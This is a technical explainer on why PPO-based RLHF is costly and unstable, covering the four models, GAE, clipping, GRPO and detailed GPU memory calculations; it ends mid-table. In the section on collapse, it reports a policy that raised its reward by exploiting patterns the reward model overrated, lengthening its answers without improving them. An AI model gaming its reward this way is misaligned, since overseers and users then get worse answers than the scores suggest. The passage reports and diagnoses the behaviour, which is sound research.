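# Why PPO-based RLHF is costly and unstable

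## How one PPO training step on a language model works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Pre-training on very large amounts of text makes it good at continuing documents, which is different from answering a request well. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a score and trains the model to increase it. The first large systems did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for simulated robots and video games.

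Developers usually train the model in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, labellers compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that gives a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other, so a difference of 1 means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the SFT model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

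OpenAI developed the recipe over three years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For writing in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model to the original 86 per cent of the time. For summarisation, models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a purely supervised model ten times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same three stages to all kinds of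 requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that when ChatGPT appeared it was common knowledge that OpenAI had used some variant of PPO, and that many early efforts elsewhere built on that.

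### The four models

A standard PPO run needs at least four models, which Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, set out as follows.

| Model | Starts as | Do its weights change? | What the step gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | a copy of the SFT model | yes | the answers; this is the model that developers keep at the end |
| Reference model | a copy of the SFT model | no | probabilities that show how far the policy has drifted |
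| Reward model | the SFT model after training on human preferences | no | one score for each finished answer |
| Critic (value model) | a copy of the reward model | yes | a prediction, at each token, of the reward still to come |

The reference model is included because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for penalising drift from the reference. The penalty keeps the policy trying varied answers when it might otherwise settle on one kind, and it keeps those answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

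The critic supplies a baseline for judging the reward model's score. A score of 0.8 is poor if the policy's answers to that prompt usually get 0.9, but very good if they usually get 0.3. Like other policy-gradient methods, PPO makes a token more likely when the outcome is above the baseline and less likely when it is below. The difference between outcome and baseline, called the advantage, sets both the direction and the size of the update. Because the critic makes a prediction at every token, it also provides some information, missing from the reward model's single score, about where in an answer things went well.

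The policy and critic in PPO can share one network, as they did in the work of Ziegler and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues separated them, which added a fourth large model, because updates to the critic could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The four models can also differ in size. The policy, critic and reward model were equally large in the summarisation work, but Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy size, including 175 billion. This saved computation, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. Lambert calculates in *Lecture 4*, the slides for a course that accompanies the textbook, that the weights alone of four 7-billion-parameter models take up about 56 gigabytes.

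### From prompts to rewards

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the summarisation work in public code and lists every setting, so its training run is convenient to follow. Each step begins with 512 Reddit posts. The policy writes a summary of each, which is slow because every token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the software stores the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave it. Training then changes the policy, but the formulas below need only these stored values from the version that wrote the summaries, which they call the old policy. That version therefore doesn't have to be kept in memory as a fifth model.

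The finished answers then pass through the other three models, which can process all the tokens of an answer at once. The reward model assigns its score at the end-of-text token. An answer that hits the length limit without one has no valid score, so the software assigns it −1, which also discourages rambling. The reference model computes its own log-probability for each token, and the critic computes a value at each position. An answer together with all these stored numbers is called a rollout.

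To state the rewards exactly, let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ the answer, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and let $s_t$ be everything that stands before token $t$: the prompt and the answer so far. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big] \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

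Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the old policy gave the token, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the reference model gives it. $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the bracket is 0.22 and the penalty is about 0.011. If the policy gave the token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty becomes a small bonus. The bracket, summed over an answer and averaged over many answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so this term is called the KL penalty.

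Choosing $\beta$ was difficult from the start. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ automatically after every batch to keep the divergence near a target.

### From rewards to advantages

Almost the whole reward arrives at the last token, and the update needs a number for each token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) provides it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out the method on simulated walking robots:

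$$\delta_t = r_t - V(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's value just before token $t$, and it is set to zero after the last token. $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at token $t$, which is the reward at that token plus the critic's new prediction minus its previous one. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ sums these errors from token $t$ to the end, indexed by $l$, with less weight on the distant ones. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, but RLHF runs normally set it to 1, which means no discounting. A higher $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes the advantage depend more on the rewards actually received and less on the critic's next prediction.

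Suppose a three-token answer gets a final reward of 1.0 and the critic's values for the tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, with $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and no KL penalty. The temporal-difference errors are $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ and $1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The advantages are calculated backwards from the last token, so the third token's advantage is 0.4, the second's is $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, and the first's is $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.48 = 0.756$. All three are positive because the answer turned out better than the critic predicted at every token, so the update will make all three tokens more likely.

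In the same example, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives advantages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, which are the final reward minus the critic's value at each token. Errors in the critic then don't bias the update on average, but every token's advantage includes all the randomness of the rest of the answer. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantages are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first two depend only on the critic. Values in between give less noise than $\lambda = 1$, but add some bias to the extent that the critic is wrong. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ is close to setting it to 1 for three tokens, but not for a long answer. A surprise 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. A bad critic can even reverse the sign of an advantage. If it had predicted 1.4 before the last token, that token's advantage would have been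 −0.4, even though the answer earned the full reward.

Most implementations then normalize the advantages to mean zero and variance one across the batch. This keeps the size of the updates steadier from batch to batch and makes each advantage relative to the rest of the batch. If the three tokens above were the entire batch, subtracting their mean advantage of 0.545 would make the second and third advantages negative.

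### The clipped updates

Now the weights change. PPO compares the policy as it currently stands, $\pi_\theta$, with the old policy through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and it adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

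$\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over the answer tokens in the batch. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2.

Suppose the second token of the example, with its advantage of 0.48, has become 1.3 times as likely as it was under the old policy. The unclipped product is $1.3 \times 0.48 = 0.624$ and the clipped one is $1.2 \times 0.48 = 0.576$. The objective takes the smaller, 0.576, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage were −0.48 with the same ratio, the products would be −0.624 and −0.576. The smaller would then be the unclipped one, and the gradient would still push the token's probability back down. Clipping therefore stops rewarding further movement in a direction that has already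 improved the objective, but it still allows harmful moves to be corrected. It does not strictly limit the ratio, because all tokens share the same weights and an update driven by other tokens can carry a clipped token's ratio well past 1.2.

The critic learns from the same batch. Its weights $\phi$ change so as to minimise a squared error:

$$L^{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2\Big], \qquad \hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t).$$

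$V_\phi(s_t)$ is the critic's current prediction, $V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ is the prediction stored with the rollout, and $\hat{G}_t$ is the target, computed from the advantages before any rescaling. In the example, the targets are 0.956, 0.98 and 1.0, and the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Other write-ups use the plain sum of later rewards as the target, which is equivalent when $\lambda = 1$. Huang and colleagues also clip the critic, so that moving a prediction more than 0.2 from its stored value in one step doesn't reduce the loss further.

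PPO updates the model several times on the same answers because generating text takes a lot of compute. This reuse is the reason for the ratio and the clip. Huang and colleagues made four passes, each with one update over all 512 answers. At the first update the policy is still identical to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it wrote itself. This holds only with dropout switched off, because dropout disables random parts of a network during training, and the same weights would then give different probabilities on each run. From the second update onwards learning is slightly off-policy, because a somewhat older version of the model wrote the text. Lambert gives two to six passes as typical and says the policy has moved too far at around six. Learning also becomes off-policy within a single pass if the batch is split into smaller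 pieces with an update after each. With one pass and no splitting, the ratio stays at 1, the clip never acts, and PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with GAE.

The original evidence for clipping comes from a setting very unlike a language model. Schulman and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that an untrained random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, which was negative because of a very bad result on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.76 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. On these tasks, having some limit on the update mattered much more than the exact clipping range. It is unclear how much of this carries over to a pretrained network with billions of weights.

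After the last pass, the software discards the rollouts, the updated policy becomes the old policy for the next step, and generation starts again. The reference model does not change. The clip limits how far the policy moves within a step, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point over the whole run. Huang and colleagues trained on a million answers at 512 per step, which comes to about 1,950 steps and 7,800 updates.

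### How a collapse shows

Collapse is a lasting fall in reward or answer quality during training, often with repetition, runaway length or exploding gradients. The definition has to mention quality as well as reward because the two can part company. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, ran plain PPO on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters and saw the training loss settle and the reward climb, while human judges and GPT-4 found the answers no better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model overrated. What did change visibly was the distance from the reference model, the length of the answers, which grew, and their perplexity, which fell. (Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text, so a low figure on its own answers means that it writes them with great confidence.)

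Developers watch several metrics at once during training. A sharp or lasting drop in mean reward is a clear warning, but a rise is only weak evidence of improvement. The KL divergence from the reference model should grow slowly. Lambert gives illustrative figures of 2 to 5 for a healthy run and above 10 for an explosion. Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, normally declines a little. If it crashes towards zero, the policy is writing nearly the same thing every time. Steadily increasing answer length suggests that the policy is getting reward for length.

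The gradient norm measures the overall size of the change a batch would make, and a spike in it can mean an update large enough to damage the weights. If more than half of the tokens hit the clip, the policy is changing too fast. If none hit it over several passes, Lambert's checklist points to a bug in which the code compares the old probabilities with themselves. Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts returns. It is one minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the returns. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that always guesses the same number scores 0. Below zero, the critic does worse than a constant guess and probably adds noise to the advantages it is meant to steady.

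### Verifiable rewards and group baselines

Developers have since moved away from the full layout by making two changes, which are easy to confuse because they are so often made together. One is to replace the reward model. Where a program can check an answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code, the result of the check can replace the reward model's score. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

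The other change removes the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with two complaints about PPO: the critic is typically as large as the policy, and it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO has the policy write a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, is

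$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token of an answer gets the same number, so the token-by-token information that a good critic could provide is gone. If all four answers are right, or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing apart from any KL term.

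The clipped objective is unchanged, but the KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward, so it is no longer part of the advantage calculation. DeepSeekMath also estimates the KL divergence differently, as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$ at each token, which is never negative. It updated the policy only once per batch of answers, so by the reasoning above the clip would have had little or no effect.

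DeepSeekMath focused on mathematics, but its reward came from a trained reward model rather than an answer checker. GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate choices, so a developer can run PPO with a critic on checked answers, or GRPO on human preferences. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train its general-purpose models, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, and later for larger-scale reasoning training with DeepSeek-R1, according to *OR Else* (2026).

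GRPO with a reward model needs three of PPO's four models. GRPO with a checker needs only the policy and the reference model, and Lambert's version of the formula treats the KL term as optional. Without that term, the reference model is unnecessary too, and only the policy remains. GRPO still uses generation, stored probabilities, the ratio and the clip, but generation takes up a larger share of the work than in PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO runs often use far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage comes entirely from comparison with the others in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per prompt.

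## Calculating the memory that four models and their rollouts need

The weights of four 7-billion-parameter models take up 56 gigabytes (GB), but a PPO run needs several times that. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, and generating answers in bulk also takes a large amount. You can calculate most of these amounts before a run from the sizes of the models and the lengths of the answers.

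### Bytes per trained parameter

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision. Most of the multiplication uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and which graphics processors (GPUs) handle quickly, while calculations that need more precision use 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the memory this requires with Adam, the usual optimiser. Each parameter has a 16-bit weight and a 16-bit gradient. Adam adds two 32-bit running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and the software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weight. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, eight times the 16-bit weight alone. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has 3 GB of weights but needs at least 24 GB for training.

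The 32-bit master copy is needed because small updates would be lost without it. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trained its policy with a learning rate of 0.000001, and a typical Adam update is about as large as the learning rate. Near 0.02, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent values only in steps of about 0.00012. Adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 in that format would therefore give 0.02 again, no matter how many times the update was repeated. In the 32-bit copy, these small changes accumulate until they are large enough to move the 16-bit copy to its next possible value.

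Published totals differ mainly because of the gradient.

| Stored for each trained parameter | 16-byte count | 18-byte count |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 4 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weight | 4 | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** | **18** |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) follows the 16-byte convention. The figures in *Memory Requirements*, a documentation page for the widely used training library DeepSpeed, add up to 18 bytes because they include 32-bit gradients. The extra precision is useful because software often sums gradients over many small batches or GPUs before each update, and a 16-bit sum loses small terms just as a 16-bit weight does.

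NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer*, the documentation for another training library, lists totals of 16, 18 and 20 bytes for different combinations of formats. Its 16-byte total is made up differently from the one in the table, because weights and gradients are both in 32 bits and no separate master copy is needed. The 20-byte total is for 16-bit weights with 16-bit gradients, presumably because the optimiser then also needs a 32-bit copy of the gradient. The term "mixed precision" therefore doesn't determine the total. Raschka's *mixed precision bfloat16* explains that a basic setup often leaves the weights in 32 bits and converts numbers only for selected operations, which can save a lot of memory elsewhere without halving the memory for the weights.

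For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two counts give 112 GB and 126 GB. The 14 GB difference is as much memory as a frozen model of that size needs.

### The sum for PPO

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, apply the 18-byte count to the standard four models. The policy and the critic take $18N$ bytes each, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The frozen reward and reference models have no gradients or optimiser state, so each takes only the $2N$ bytes of its 16-bit weights:

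$$18N + 18N + 2N + 2N = 40N.$$

For 7 billion parameters, this comes to 280 GB. SFT trains only one model and needs 126 GB, so PPO needs 2.22 times as much. With the 16-byte count, the PPO total falls by a tenth to $36N$, or 252 GB, but the ratio barely changes, rising to 2.25.

Those sums assume four models of equal size. The next table uses the 18-byte count for a 7-billion-parameter run, a 70-billion-parameter run, and a run that pairs a 70-billion-parameter policy with a much smaller critic and reward model.

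| Model | All four at 7 billion | All four at 70 billion | Policy and reference at 70 billion, critic and reward model at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 126 GB | 1,260 GB | 1,260 GB |
| Critic | 126 GB | 1,260 GB | 126 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 140 GB | 14 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| **Total** | **280 GB** | **2,800 GB** | **1,540 GB** |
| Compared with SFT of the policy | 2.22 times | 2.22 times | 1.22 times |

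On GPUs with 80 GB of memory, the three runs would need at least 4, 35 and 20 GPUs, not counting the memory needed to generate or process text. Using a small critic avoids most of the extra memory PPO needs. The largest InstructGPT is an extreme case, with a policy of 175 billion parameters and a reward model and critic of 6 billion parameters each. By the same count, its four models need 3,620 GB, only 15 per cent more than SFT of the policy. Four models of 175 billion parameters would need 7,000 GB.

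When all four models are the same size, the two trained ones account for 90 per cent of the total memory, so developers can save little on the frozen ones. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, point out that frozen models are easy to compress or move to other machines, but storing both at one byte per weight would save only 14 GB of the 280. Replacing the reward model with an automatic checker also saves 14 GB. The critic takes up 126 GB, and leaving it out accounts for nearly all the model memory that GRPO saves. In principle, freezing the critic saves memory too. Li and colleagues froze a critic they had already trained, which removed its optimiser state and backward pass from every step. For a 7-billion-parameter critic, that would reduce 126 GB to 14.

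### The key-value cache

The memory counted so far depends only on the models, while the rest depends on how much text the run processes at once. The largest part of the rest is usually the key-value cache.

A language model's attention layers let each new token draw on all the earlier ones. To make this possible, every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. Generating software keeps these vectors in memory, because it would otherwise have to compute them again for the entire text each time it added a token. If a model has $L$ layers and $H$ key-value heads (parallel units of attention) of dimension $d_h$, and each number takes $b$ bytes, then $n$ answers of $T$ tokens to prompts of $S$ tokens need

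$$M_{\text{KV}} = n\,(S+T) \times 2\,L\,H\,d_h\,b \ \text{ bytes.}$$

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Besta and colleagues give the same formula for a single answer, but they count stored numbers rather than bytes and use the model's width in place of $H d_h$. The width equals $H d_h$ in standard attention, where every head has its own keys and values.

A typical older 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and 32 heads of dimension 128. With 2-byte numbers, each token takes $2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 128 \times 2 = 524{,}288$ bytes in the key-value cache. Suppose that each step uses 512 answers, as in the run by Huang and colleagues, and that each reaches 1,024 tokens including its prompt. If the software holds all the answers at once, the cache needs about 275 GB, almost as much as all four models together. At 32,768 tokens each, a length that reasoning models can reach, it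 needs about 8.8 TB, over thirty times as much as the models.

Many newer models shrink the key-value cache by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Using 8 key-value heads instead of 32 cuts the cache by a factor of four, to 128 KiB per token, 64 GiB for the batch of 1,024-token sequences and 2 TiB for the batch of 32,768-token sequences. The longer batch still needs 32 times as much cache as the shorter one.

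Li and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Each step used 1,024 answers of at most 5,120 tokens. Storing the keys and values for all of these answers at full length would take 720 GiB, not counting the prompts. The run had no reward model or KL penalty, so it needed only the policy and the critic, which take about 144 GB at 18 bytes per parameter. Only about a third of the answers reached the length limit at the start of training, so the run needed less than the full 720 GiB, but generation could still have used several times as much memory as the models.

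Systems avoid holding that much at once by generating in waves, finishing some answers and freeing their memory before starting others. For example, suppose each of eight 80 GB GPUs holds its own copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy and has 60 GB free for the cache. With 32 key-value heads, each GPU has room for about 114,000 tokens. The 512 short answers fit easily, but only three answers of 32,768 tokens fit on each GPU, or 24 on all eight, so the long batch takes 22 waves. With 8 key-value heads, thirteen of these long answers fit on each GPU, and the batch takes five waves.

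This schedule is pessimistic, since the cache starts small and grows with each token, and answers end at different lengths. Good software starts a new answer as soon as an old one finishes. Still, Besta and colleagues are right that generating fewer answers at a time lowers peak memory but means more steps must run one after another.

GRPO and any other method in which the model generates its own training text need the same cache as PPO for the same number and length of answers. The reward model, reference model and critic don't need to keep a cache when they score a finished answer, because they process all its tokens together.

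### Activations and the output table

During a model update, each layer's intermediate results, called activations, have to stay in memory until the backward pass has used them to calculate gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that activations for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model take about 60 GB for 32 texts of roughly a thousand tokens each. That is twenty times the size of the weights and more than twice the 24 GB that the weights, gradients and optimiser state take together.

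According to Besta and colleagues, activation memory in training grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the number of layers and the width of the model. The GPT-2 model has 48 layers with a width of 1,600, and the example model has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, so the example model needs roughly 1.7 times as much memory per token, or around 100 GB for 32,768 tokens. Those tokens could be 32 of the shorter answers or a single long one. A model that only scores text needs much less, because it can reuse the same working memory for each layer.

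Two techniques reduce the memory that activations need. The first is to store only some of them and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which reduces the 60 GB in the GPT-2 example to about 8 GB for roughly a third more computation. The same proportion would reduce the 100 GB to about 14 GB. The second is to process a few answers at a time and add up their gradients before making one update. Memory then has to hold activations for only those few answers, whereas a cache may hold a whole batch. One complete answer must still fit unless the software splits it across GPUs, so long answers can be a problem even in small batches. According to DeepSpeed, this temporary memory can equal the weights, gradients and optimiser state combined when sequences are long.

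PPO has to do all this for the critic as well as the policy. If the two train at the same time, the activations of both are in memory, but if they train one after the other, peak activation memory is only that of the larger set.

The policy's last layer adds a further item that is easy to overlook. At each position it produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and only by comparing all these scores can the software work out the probability of the token that the policy chose. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, at 4 bytes per score, the table takes

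$$8{,}192 \times 128{,}000 \times 4 \approx 4.2 \text{ GB.}$$

The backward pass may need a second table of the same size for the gradients. One answer of 32,768 tokens produces a 16.8 GB table, and all 512 short answers together would produce 268 GB. The PPO formulas use only one number from each row, so software can compute the table in slices, keep the log-probability of the chosen token and discard the rest. The reference model has an output table too, but the critic and the reward model don't need a large one because they have a single output per position.

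### Stored experience

What remains of a rollout after all this is tiny. For each token, the update needs the log-probabilities from the old policy and from the reference model, the critic's prediction, the advantage and the critic's target. Five numbers at 4 bytes each make 20 bytes per token. The batch of 512 short answers takes about 10 MB, and the batch of 512 long ones takes

$$512 \times 32{,}768 \times 20 \approx 335 \text{ MB,}$$

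plus a little more for the tokens themselves. The cache for the same long batch, if the software held it all at once, would be about 26,000 times as large. A rollout needs a lot of memory while the policy is writing it and almost none afterwards, so keeping a batch for several passes of updates adds next to nothing to the memory bill.

The stored rollout data is small because it includes only one probability per token. Storing the old policy's full distribution over 128,000 vocabulary entries would take 512,000 bytes per token, nearly as much as the key-value cache.

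### Why the literature gives both "2.2 times" and "over 3 times"

Srivastava and Aggarwal get 2.22 by counting only weights, gradients and optimiser state for four models of equal size. They deliberately leave out activations, the cache and temporary buffers, which vary with the software. Their count is the total over all GPUs. Santacroce and colleagues state that PPO needs over three times the memory of SFT. They compare the two for a 7-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight GPUs, and they give memory per GPU, including activations.

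Sharding divides a model's data among GPUs so that each holds only a part, which changes the ratio of PPO's memory to SFT's on each GPU. Santacroce and colleagues sharded the optimiser state, including the master copy, but kept complete weights and gradients on every GPU. By the 16-byte count, a trained model then takes $4 + 12/8 = 5.5$ bytes per parameter on each of the eight GPUs. A frozen model still takes 2, since it has no optimiser state to divide. PPO needs $5.5 + 5.5 + 2 + 2 = 15$ bytes, against 5.5 for SFT. The frozen models now account for over a quarter of PPO's total, up from a small share without sharding.

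| How the software divides the models | SFT, bytes per parameter on each GPU | PPO, bytes per parameter on each GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division, 18-byte count | 18 | 40 | 2.22 |
| No division, 16-byte count | 16 | 36 | 2.25 |
| Optimiser state over 8 GPUs, 16-byte count | 5.5 | 15 | 2.73 |
| Optimiser state over a very large number of GPUs, 16-byte count | 4 | 12 | 3.00 |
| Everything over 8 GPUs, 16-byte count | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

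So this kind of sharding explains a good part of the gap, but it can't raise the ratio above 3, however many GPUs are used. The rest of the gap must come from activations and other temporary memory.

The evidence for that part is weaker. Full PPO on the 7-billion-parameter model did not fit on the machine, so Santacroce and colleagues ran it on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and scaled up the result, using a lighter variant of PPO that they could run at both sizes. They estimated 220 GB per GPU, including 111.8 GB for the models and 101.3 GB for activations. The model figure is close to the sum above, since 15 bytes for each of 7 billion parameters is 105 GB. The activation figure is hard to explain. They list a batch size of one per GPU and texts of 800 tokens, for which the rough conversion from GPT-2 gives about 5 GB for the policy and critic together. Their figure may include large temporary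 buffers, or the scaling may have exaggerated it.

For equal-sized models, 2.2 is a reliable figure for the models' total memory. The figure of "over 3" for each GPU's memory in one setup is plausible but extrapolated. Neither figure applies to a run with a small critic or includes a cache for hundreds of long answers.

### Fragmentation, timing and other limits of the arithmetic

Training can run out of memory even when the calculated total fits. Software constantly allocates and frees blocks of memory of different sizes, which leaves the free space in scattered pieces. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with, in some extreme cases, over 30 per cent of it still free, because no single piece was big enough for the next block. Software also tends to copy all the gradients into one continuous buffer before exchanging them between GPUs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter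 model, a 32-bit buffer takes 6 GB. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 28 GB, although software can reuse a smaller buffer instead.

In other respects the sums are too high, because generation, scoring and training do not reach their peak memory use at the same time. Generation needs the policy's weights and the cache. Scoring needs the weights of the other three models, and training needs the policy and critic with all their gradients and optimiser state, plus activations. For four 7-billion-parameter models and the batch of short answers, adding the models to the cache gives 555 GB. If the software moved everything idle out of GPU memory, generation would need only 289 GB, with 14 GB for the policy's weights and 275 GB for the cache. Training would need 252 GB plus activations, but the cache would be gone by then. However, the software would have to move 266 GB out before generation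 and bring most of it back afterwards, at every step. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that such transfers could take up to half of the training time in some earlier systems that kept part of a model in ordinary computer memory.

Sharding also saves memory at the expense of speed. Dividing everything evenly over 64 GPUs would reduce the 280 GB to 4.4 GB on each, but the GPUs must then collect the missing weights from one another whenever they compute with a layer. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that this raises the volume of communication by half. Recomputing activations and generating in waves also save memory by taking longer. How much longer depends on the hardware, the software and the lengths of the answers, so it can't be calculated from memory use alone.

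## Measured memory use and experiments that reduce it

Calculations like these predict real memory use fairly well if they also include activations, the key-value cache and how the software divides the models. In *RPEG*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared such predictions with the measured peak on each GPU in 123 configurations, using Llama models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1 to 128 GPUs, and found an average error of 15.1 per cent. The predictions for generation and scoring were systematically too low because the formulas leave out the 2 to 3 GB that the GPU's runtime software takes. The answers were only 128 tokens long, so the comparison hardly tests the predictions for the key-value cache, which can take up most of the memory in reasoning runs. When planning a run, Besta and colleagues leave 10 per cent of each GPU free for fragmentation and other overheads, which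 would have been far too little in some earlier RLHF software.

### Reserved memory and fragmentation

Much of the software for training language models runs on PyTorch, a programming library that manages GPU memory through a pool. Getting memory from the GPU's driver is slow, so when a program frees a block, PyTorch keeps it for later use. Memory use therefore has two measures. Allocated memory is what live data occupies. Reserved memory is everything PyTorch has taken from the driver, including the free blocks in its pool.

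Fragmentation increases reserved memory. If the pool contains three separate free blocks of 1 GB and the program needs a 2 GB block, PyTorch reserves another 2 GB from the driver, and the three old blocks stay idle. PPO is prone to this because each step switches between tasks that need blocks of different sizes. Simple generation code, for example, allocates a slightly larger cache for every new token and frees the previous one. The leftover blocks are still in the pool when training begins to need large blocks for gradients and activations.

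*Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured memory use in two open RLHF frameworks, DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat, on a machine with four 24 GB GPUs. In DeepSpeed-Chat, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the critic had 350 million. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. The table gives peaks in GB. Fragmentation is the gap between reserved and allocated memory at moments when PyTorch had to request more from the driver, so the columns don't add up exactly.

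| Savings switched on | Allocated | Reserved | Fragmentation | Reserved, with the pool emptied between phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
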